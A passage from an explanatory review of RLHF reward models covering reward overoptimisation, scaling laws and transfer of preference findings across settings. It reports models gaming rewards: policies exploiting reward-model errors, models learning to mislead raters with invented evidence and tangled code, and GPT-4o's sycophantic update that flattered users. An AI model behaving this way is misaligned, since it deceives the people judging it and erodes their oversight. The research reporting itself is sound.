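The paper tested this with six reward models, including one that ranked every answer perfectly but gave rewards with low variance. That model improved the policy more slowly than several less accurate ones. Over the first pass through the training prompts, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, largely because the comparison included the perfect model, which was designed to produce slow improvement. The experiments used another reward model as the "true" reward,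 so they explain how training proceeds but don't show that people would prefer the resulting answers. With longer training, accuracy matters more, because an inaccurate reward can eventually make the policy worse.

One way to remove arbitrary spacing between scores is to use ranks. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each answer's score with the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that it beats. Stretching or squeezing the original scores doesn't change this share as long as their order stays the same. But ranks create wide gaps between answers that are almost equally good.

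### When a reward error helps

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of an error depends on how often the policy writes the answer in question. In the simplest version of their model, training changes an answer's score inside the policy (its logit) at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy gives a vague but correct answer about the pedals half the time, an excellent answer 1% of the time and useless answers otherwise. Their true rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the average is 0.26. The vague answer's logit then grows at a rate of 0.12 and the excellent one's at 0.0074, so training at first moves the policy towards the vague answer about 16 times as strongly.

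If the reward model wrongly scores the vague answer 0, the average falls to 0.01. The excellent answer's logit then grows at a rate of 0.0099, while the vague answer's shrinks. The error makes the reward model less accurate but training more effective. Other errors make almost no difference, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy hardly ever writes.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to weight ranking errors by the harm they would do. The weighted measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning apply a high-scoring model's training recipe to their own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

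## What happens to quality when a model is trained to score well?

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons measures how well it judges ordinary outputs, but training favours outputs with unusually high scores. Some score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. As a developer pushes the score higher, overrated outputs can make up a growing share of what the language model writes.

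### Why selection can break a good proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss a simple case in which the reward is an output's true quality plus random noise. If both follow a bell curve and average zero, then

expected quality = reward · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an output with a reward of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. The improvement in quality is then half the improvement in reward. Expected quality still rises whenever the reward does, so this kind of noise can explain why a gain is disappointing but not why quality falls.

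Quality can fall when the reward model's largest errors are among its highest scores. Suppose a model answers the question about bicycle pedals, and 99% of its answers get a reward equal to their true quality, spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other 1% are written in a polished, confident style that the reward model overrates. Their true quality is 2, but their reward is 12. Across all answers, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.94. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages:

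| Answers sampled | Reward of the selected answer | Quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

If a reward model overrates about 1 in 100 answers, picking its top-scored answer from 10 samples mostly finds good answers, because an overrated one turns up only about 10% of the time. With 100 samples, an overrated answer turns up 63% of the time and always gets the highest score, so the selected answer is on average slightly worse than one picked at random. The reward model would still look excellent on a test set of 100 ordinary answers, because only about one of them would be overrated.

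### The rise and fall of summary quality

Stiennon and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall with human raters. They trained summarisation policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, and people compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. As optimisation increased, the reward model predicted that people's preference for the summaries would keep rising, even after it had begun to fall. Among the most heavily optimised policies, those with higher rewards produced summaries that people liked less.

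Measuring such a curve takes fresh human judgments at every level of optimisation. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that Ouyang and colleagues had trained. They had the gold model label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and optimised outputs against the smaller models. They then checked the results with the gold model.

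The gold score rose and then fell, following a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: gain = α√KL − β · KL

reinforcement learning: gain = √KL · (α − β log √KL)

KL is the KL divergence, α describes how much the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The gain peaks and then returns to zero, at four times the peak's KL divergence under the best-of-n formula and about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula.

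For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with the number of samples, n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 points when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also fit data with up to 60,000.

They also found that policies reached higher gold scores when the reward model was larger or had been trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation because they started out better, but their scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies.

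In these experiments, the KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but a policy at a given KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

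The main limitation of this work is that the "true" reward is itself the score of a "gold" model. The curves show how a small reward model's errors grow when a policy exploits them, but not the errors that people make. If the gold model had learned from raters to favour a confident tone, a policy that became more confident would seem to improve. The experiments therefore can't show at what point people who checked the output carefully would find its quality starting to fall.

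Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods and measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

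### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the gain can't exceed

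σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of answers in the data that could also serve as answers to a new prompt. The formula has two limits because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers, and because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. However far the policy moves, the data can't help it find anything better than the best of those.

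The second limit rises very slowly. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the maximum gain by only 38%. A developer with little data should therefore also stop early, since moving the policy further adds risk but no information about which answers are good.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 300,000 labelled comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The labels again came from a reward model, though at 70 billion parameters it was much larger than the one Gao and colleagues used. The formula also describes the best achievable gain, which levels off, so it doesn't predict how far quality falls when a policy goes past that point.

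### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

These laws describe what happened after optimisation. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) try to forecast the gain before optimisation, using a set of outputs that several people have rated.

They represent optimisation by giving each output in the set a weight proportional to exp(t · r), where r is its proxy score. When t is 0, all outputs count equally, and as t grows, high-scoring outputs count more. These weights have the same form as the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with t equal to 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

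For a small t, the average human rating rises by about t times the covariance between ratings and proxy scores. The KL divergence, which Choi and colleagues call d, grows with the square of t, because small changes in the weights barely move the distribution at first. More precisely, d is about t²s²/2, where s is the standard deviation of the proxy scores, so t is about √(2d)/s. Putting this into the expression for the rating gives a gain of A√d, where

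A = √2 · Cov(rating, proxy score) / s

A therefore measures how well the proxy's scores agree with human ratings across the whole set. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.21 with the proxy, A is about 0.30.

The relationship may be different among the outputs that gain weight. If the proxy separates bad summaries from good ones but not good ones from excellent ones, moving further towards high scores helps less and less. A second term, Bd, accounts for this curvature. B depends on whether outputs with extreme proxy scores, at either end, have better ratings than average, with a correction for a lopsided distribution of scores. The full law is

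gain ≈ A√d + Bd

Suppose A is 0.30, B is −0.20 and d is 0.10. The first term is 0.30 × √0.10 ≈ 0.095 and the second is −0.20 × 0.10 = −0.02, so the gain is about 0.075. A developer who looked only at the average agreement between proxy and people would expect 0.095, about a quarter more than the actual gain. Two proxies with the same correlation with human ratings can have different values of B, so a developer can't tell from the correlation alone which will keep improving outputs for longer.

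The law has the same form as the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. They fitted their formula to results over a wide range, whereas Choi and colleagues derived theirs as an approximation for very small d. With the numbers above, Choi and colleagues' law would put the peak at d = 0.56, but their proof doesn't show that the approximation holds that far out. They say that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off and doesn't predict an eventual fall.

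They tested the forecast on public datasets of summaries, translations and stories, using 30% of the outputs to estimate A and B and the rest to check the prediction. In one test on summaries, one rater's scores served as the proxy, and the average of the other raters' scores served as the human judgment. At d = 0.10, the average gain was 0.215 points. The full forecast was off by 0.017 points on average, and the forecast from A alone was off by 0.031. On stories, the second term made little difference.

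Choi and colleagues also tried a forecast based only on how reliable the ratings were, and it did much worse. When GPT-4o's scores were the proxy, this forecast was off by 0.151, while predicting no gain was off by 0.068. Agreement among raters is therefore a poor predictor of how much people will gain from optimising a particular proxy.

The forecast covers only very light optimisation. The main tests stop at d = 0.10, although checks on two datasets went up to 0.20. Choosing the better of two answers can reach a d of log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19, and choosing the best of 16 can reach about 1.8. B is also hard to estimate, since its uncertainty range included zero in 25% to 53% of the trials, depending on the dataset. Coefficients from one dataset were useful for another, but less accurate than ones estimated from that dataset's own ratings.

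Actual training also raised scores less than ideal reweighting would. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 968 comparisons, then scored its answers with a second reward model that wasn't used in training. The score rose by 0.021 points, about half the 0.042-point gain from ideal reweighting of the same candidate answers at the same KL divergence. No person rated these answers, so we don't know whether people would have noticed even that gain.

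### More approval without more correct answers

When a policy exploits an error that only the reward model makes, people can see that the outputs have got worse. If raters make the same error, their approval can rise while quality stays the same or falls. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this on tasks with known answers.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text, usually about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write test cases and run the code. On both tasks, raters earned more money for correct judgments.

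The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. The third was for programming, where there was too little human data to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

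| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that wrong answers became more convincing.

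After training, the reading model's arguments contradicted themselves less and contained more believable invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters hadn't become careless, since they still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people much less often.

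### Does the result survive scrutiny?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that they set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. The program cut each text to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the cut text. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the text.

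A policy can't learn to answer questions about a story it hasn't seen, and a reward model that hasn't seen the story can't reward correct answers. So the policy could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment that used Arena votes, giving the full text to both the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%.

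The missing text explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The fall must have been due at least partly to the older model or the lack of reasoning, although their summary attributes the problem entirely to the missing information. They tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

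*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies cut long texts to save computation, and that hiding the text from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. This reasonably defends the reward model's limited view, since real raters often can't check an answer. But it doesn't justify hiding the text from the policy, which made improving correctness nearly impossible.

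The human results still show that people approve more wrong answers when a model has learned to be persuasive, but not that standard RLHF usually teaches persuasion instead of accuracy. When a model has the information to answer correctly and the reward model can recognise a correct answer, being right may be the easier way to score well.

There is some evidence of similar behaviour in other tasks. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to over 80%, an increase of 48%. In a simulated marketplace, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

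### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it published more detail about the training and testing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

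The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

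Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But they had not been testing specifically for sycophancy, and no evaluation that could affect the release measured it. OpenAI trusted the positive results from users over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

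OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial wasn't an independent check, because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the model had been trained partly on users' ratings. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with users would do well in both training and the trial. Unlike hired raters, ChatGPT's users were rating answers about their own ideas and problems.

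OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the new signal. It is therefore unknown how much of the problem came from users' ratings. In its first account, OpenAI also described such ratings as a regular part of training, so the problem may have been how heavily this update relied on them.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help catch advice that people later regret, but users can stay satisfied for a long time with a model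 that always agrees with them.

### When fixing one bias strengthens another

Once developers find a bias, an obvious remedy is to subtract it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can push the policy towards a different bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against a strong public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

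new reward = reward − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They compared no penalty (λ = 0) with penalties of 4 and 8, and ran each setting four times. As the penalty increased, the averages changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
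| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that the model states more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and the model did not become measurably more sycophantic.

Without the length penalty, RLHF left both stated confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy dropped caveats because they take extra words, which the penalty discourages, and because reward models tend to favour text that sounds confident.

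Confidence rose only slightly, though, while accuracy fell much more. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the right answer, which would lower accuracy without any change in what the policy exploited. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could differ with other models. A bad reward doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with wrong answers and found no significant change in how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

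Length may also be connected to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour endorsement, although this did not happen in their training experiment.

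### Why tests on fixed data miss the change

Developers usually check a correction by running the new reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, to see whether its scores still rise with length and whether its accuracy holds up. A correction that passes this check may still fail during training, which produces new answers that depend on the model being trained.

Suppose a reward model gives one extra point for a confident tone and one for length, and a developer removes the point for length. Two starting models each write confidently 20% of the time. The first model's cautious answers are long because they include caveats, and its confident answers are short. The second model's answers are the same length in either tone.

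With the original reward, the first model's confident and cautious answers each get one extra point, so training leaves the share of confident answers at 20%. After the correction, only the confident answers get the point, and with a KL penalty of 0.5, their share rises to 65%. The second model's confident answers lead by one point both before and after the correction, so the correction leaves their share at 65%.

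A test on fixed data can't distinguish these cases, since the reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical in each. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They construct four starting models for which a correction either succeeds, succeeds but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another without improving quality, or removes so much that quality falls. Every possible score on the fixed data is the same in all four cases, even if the test includes the true quality of each answer, so a larger or better-labelled test set of the same kind can't distinguish them either.

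They also tested published corrections by using the corrected reward models to select answers. One method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of chat prompts. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, as best-of-n does, the four strongest reward models all now gave higher scores to shorter answers. For three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one. On a set of mathematics problems, all five reward models tested still gave higher scores to longer answers after the correction.

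The remedy is to train a model or select its answers with the original reward, then do the same with the corrected reward. Developers need to compare the true quality of the resulting answers, and several features besides the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two different starting models. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had gone rather than moved to another feature. Twelve found that the trained model had improved but did not check a stated set of other features. Even a full check can rule out only the biases it measures.

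## How far do findings from other settings carry over to conversational models?

A correction to a reward model can work with one starting model and fail with another, so a result from one experiment may not hold for another system. The same caution applies to most research on human feedback, because much of it studies summaries, translations or single answers, while chatbots hold open-ended conversations on any subject, in many languages and sometimes aloud.

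Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, give a useful starting point for judging whether a finding carries over. They describe each comparison in a preference dataset as the result of three steps:

P(prompt) × P(two answers, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and answers)

Changing any of the three can change what the data show. For example, if both answers in every pair give correct directions for removing bicycle pedals, the choices can't show whether raters care about accuracy. The formula doesn't cover how developers use the data. The list should therefore also include the strength of optimisation, because a reward model that selects well among ten answers may select badly among a hundred.

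| What has to match | What to check | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Subject, language, length of the conversation, whether there is a right answer | News articles to summarise; questions about medication |
| Candidate answers | Which models wrote them, and how the answers in a pair differ | Garbled text from an old model; fluent text with one subtle error |
| Raters | Who they are, what they were asked, what they can check | Crowdworkers following guidelines; users rating advice on their own problems |
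| Strength of optimisation | How far training or selection pushes the score | The best of 4 answers; a long run of reinforcement learning |

A finding carries over only as far as these four things match.

### What seven datasets measure

Most studies of raters' preferences test features chosen in advance, such as length or flattery. Movva and colleagues instead use an algorithm to find the features. For each pair of answers, they turn both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, on these differences. It learns 32 ways the answers in a dataset tend to differ, and a typical pair differs in about four of them.

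A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and another checks the description against 300 new pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, for a given length.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets: votes from Arena, the conversations of Bai and colleagues (HH-RLHF), PRISM, Community Alignment, upvoted Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the Tulu 3 preference data. On five of these, they compared the features with a reward model trained on the same data. The features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, and the reward model averaged 0.766, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance.

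That share ranged from 93% on Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. A short list of features therefore predicts Arena votes almost as well as a reward model does, but misses most of what is predictable in HH-RLHF. Part of what it misses may be how well an answer fits its prompt, since the features describe only the answers. The reward model itself scored only 0.716 on Arena, so the features do not explain most of what decides those votes, even though they capture most of what is predictable about them.

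Raters' explanations give some independent support. In Community Alignment, 60% of the written reasons for a choice matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

The datasets often reward opposite things:

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in predicted win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | Arena | −31 |
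| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Uses informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Has a neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |
| Gives a definite, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Asserts definite opinions | PRISM | −8 |
| Emphasises environmental sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 |

These features came from separate analyses, so their definitions don't match exactly. Movva and colleagues therefore had a language model mark the same set of features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, and the conflicts remained. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's raters strongly disliked it.

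### Why the datasets disagree

Raters probably disagree about refusals because of their roles as well as their values. An Arena voter who asks for something harmful usually wants it, whereas Bai and colleagues asked some of their crowdworkers to pick the more harmful answer and then counted that answer as the worse one. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains the reward model on contradictory judgments.

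The result for sustainability depends on the prompts. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including in answers to someone who asks how to reduce their household's emissions.

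The differences between candidate answers limit what ratings can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and those answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing different values, and these differ more in content. PRISM's ratings are therefore weak evidence of which kind of content people prefer, however many there are.

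Even within one dataset, the average preference may not hold for every rater. In Community Alignment, writing an answer in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered its win rate by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

### Changing the labels

To test whether such findings are useful in training, Movva and colleagues looked for Arena pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs where this difference was strongest, and trained a small reward model on the modified data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

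The original 8.9% shows that the reward model had learned to favour the unsafe answer. Relabelling corrected much of this, but the model still chose wrongly more than half the time, and the researchers did not use it to train a policy. The new labels also reflect the researchers' judgment instead of the voters', so the data no longer show what Arena's users prefer.

The same change altered Arena's ranking, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which would raise its chance of beating a previously equal rival from 50% to about 66%. A high place on Arena therefore partly reflects how readily a model complies with harmful requests.

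Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because raters might choose based on correctness, which the study's features are unlikely to detect. Their results therefore can't show how raters weigh accuracy against style. They also removed non-English prompts and conversations of more than 2,048 tokens. The features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them, although a reward model can learn the correlation either way.

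### From Reddit posts to news, and from summaries to translations

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models on Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles without further training. Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with raters' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, while raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The policy did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on human-written news summaries, although its summaries were only about half as long.

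This is good evidence that a reward model can learn something general about summaries, but only the prompts changed much. The task was still summarisation, the researchers still supervised the raters, and nobody optimised a policy further on news. The comparison between policies is also less impressive than it looks, because the human-written news summaries were a weak standard. Raters preferred the article's first three sentences to them. The difference in length also makes the comparison harder to interpret, though it probably counted against the Reddit model.

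Choi and colleagues forecast how much light optimisation would raise human ratings, and measured how much accuracy they lost by changing datasets. In all three changes they tried, coefficients taken from the first dataset predicted the gain better than assuming there would be none, and adding ratings from the new dataset improved the forecast. When they moved from summaries to translations, for instance, using ratings of 30% of the translations reduced the average error from 0.0436 to 0.0259.

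When only the prompts or outputs have changed, Choi and colleagues suggest that a small pilot with repeated ratings may be enough to check the borrowed coefficients. When the proxy or the human judgment it stands for has changed, they recommend estimating the coefficients again. Their method does not cover interactive RLHF, so even new coefficients would not be enough there.

### Can a language model stand in for the raters?

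Many experiments on overoptimisation and on combining preferences use a model instead of people to give feedback. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works by running the same training methods with simulated and human feedback. They started from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and compared its answers with those of an OpenAI model on 805 instructions.

The simulated raters matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The simulated and human rankings of training methods and existing models had a rank correlation of 0.98. Some cases were easy to rank because the models differed so much, with an untrained LLaMA model winning 7% of human comparisons and GPT-4 winning 70%, but the correlation was still 0.94 among the models trained for the study.

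Agreement on single pairs was not enough to reproduce what happened in training. When Dubois and colleagues trained on human feedback, people's preference for the outputs rose and then fell as optimisation continued. When a single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the feedback and judged the outputs, the measured preference did not fall. A researcher relying on that simulation would have concluded that further optimisation was safe. To reproduce the fall, Dubois and colleagues used 13 simulated raters with different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of their choices at random during training.

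This made the simulation more realistic but the resulting model worse:

| Source of training feedback | Win rate when people judged |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| One GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with added noise | 43% |

The model in the last row improved by about 10 points according to simulated raters, but not at all according to people. Simulation can therefore identify a better training method without showing how much people will like the trained model.

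Human feedback gave the best result even though people's judgments were much less consistent than GPT-4's, so noise alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason it did best is that crowdworkers from the same pool supplied the feedback and judged the results, which favours a model fitted to their tastes. The experiment also covered only simple, single-turn requests and one small model.

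### Reading an answer and hearing it

Developers might train a voice assistant on preferences that people gave for text. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether those preferences still hold when answers are read aloud. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers, and converted the answers to speech. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to read or listen, and each answer received about nine ratings in each format.

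On average, readers and listeners favored the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement is noise, since two groups of readers would also disagree about close pairs, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only clearer preferences. But a statistical test showed that the effect of format on preferences varied from prompt to prompt, so noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

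Context seems to matter. The winner changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, compared with 35% of those that stood alone. All participants read the earlier conversation as text, so listeners had to connect what they heard to what they had read. Only 40 prompts relied on the previous turn, though, and the exact rates are uncertain.

Length also affected listeners less than readers, though the evidence for a difference is modest (p = 0.045). On a 100-point scale, an answer one standard deviation longer got ratings 4.9 points higher from readers and 3.5 points higher from listeners. Broukhim and colleagues suggest this is because listeners can't skim an answer or see its length at a glance.

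Listeners also chose a winner at smaller rating gaps than readers did, averaging 28 points compared with 42. A developer who treats small gaps as ties would therefore need a different cut-off for speech. A more expressive voice reduced the difference between listeners and readers, so the main synthetic voice's flat delivery may explain part of it. The answers had been written for reading, and the results might differ for answers written to be heard.

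The study also supports a limited use of simulated raters. People agreed more with one another when AI models gave two answers very different scores. A single human rating matched the whole group's choice 76% to 78% of the time in the pairs with the largest AI score gaps, and about half the time in those with the smallest. A developer could use AI scores to decide which pairs need more human ratings, even without trusting the AI to pick the better answer.

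### Longer conversations

There is little direct evidence about long conversations. In the datasets Movva and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of conversations exceeded the study's 2,048-token limit. Bai and colleagues collected choices throughout a conversation, but each choice compared only two options for the next reply.

A reply can be preferred over another and still make the conversation worse. Suppose a user says that a bicycle pedal won't come off. One reply asks which side it is on, and the other advises using more force. The question takes an extra turn but could reveal that the user has been tightening the left pedal. In HH-RLHF, direct advice had a win rate 7 points higher than a clarifying question. The data can't show whether the advice also led to a better outcome, because the comparison ends before the user replies.

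Outsiders may be adequate substitutes for users when rating short exchanges. Broukhim and colleagues found that outside readers' average score for the answers differed by only 0.4 points from that of the people who had held the conversations. But similar averages can hide disagreement about individual answers, and the researchers had screened out offensive and distressing content. The result is therefore weak support for using outsiders to rate a long conversation about someone's personal problems.

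### Other languages

Raters can become less reliable when only the language changes. In the machine translation results, crowdworkers ranked English–German systems much as professionals did, but did little better than guessing for Chinese–English. Style preferences may also change, because languages have different norms for expressing doubt.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compares how models express certainty in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt were hedges. Strong expressions of certainty made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. These patterns broadly match what linguists have documented about each language.

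A hedge that makes an English answer seem evasive may be ordinary politeness in Japanese, and a reward model trained on English choices could wrongly penalise it. The danger of confident errors seems more general, since the paper finds that people rely too heavily on confident answers across languages. Developers can probably expect overreliance in a new language, but they should test again which phrases cause it.

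Nationality may matter even when everyone writes in English. In Community Alignment's English data, raters from different countries differed in how much they liked plain prose compared with an outline or a formal letter template.

### From raters' bias to a model's behaviour

Evidence about how people judge answers does not automatically carry over to what models learn from those judgments. Hosking and colleagues explored what models learn by comparing Llama 2 13B with Command 52B. At the same level of rated quality, people found Llama 2 more assertive. Because Llama 2 had been trained with RLHF, they suggested that RLHF might raise assertiveness more than it raises quality.

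The comparison can't establish this because the models came from different companies and differed in size, training data and how strongly they followed instructions about style. Command had also learned from human preference scores, although not through reinforcement learning on its own outputs. Hosking and colleagues called the result preliminary and proposed testing models built from the same base model.

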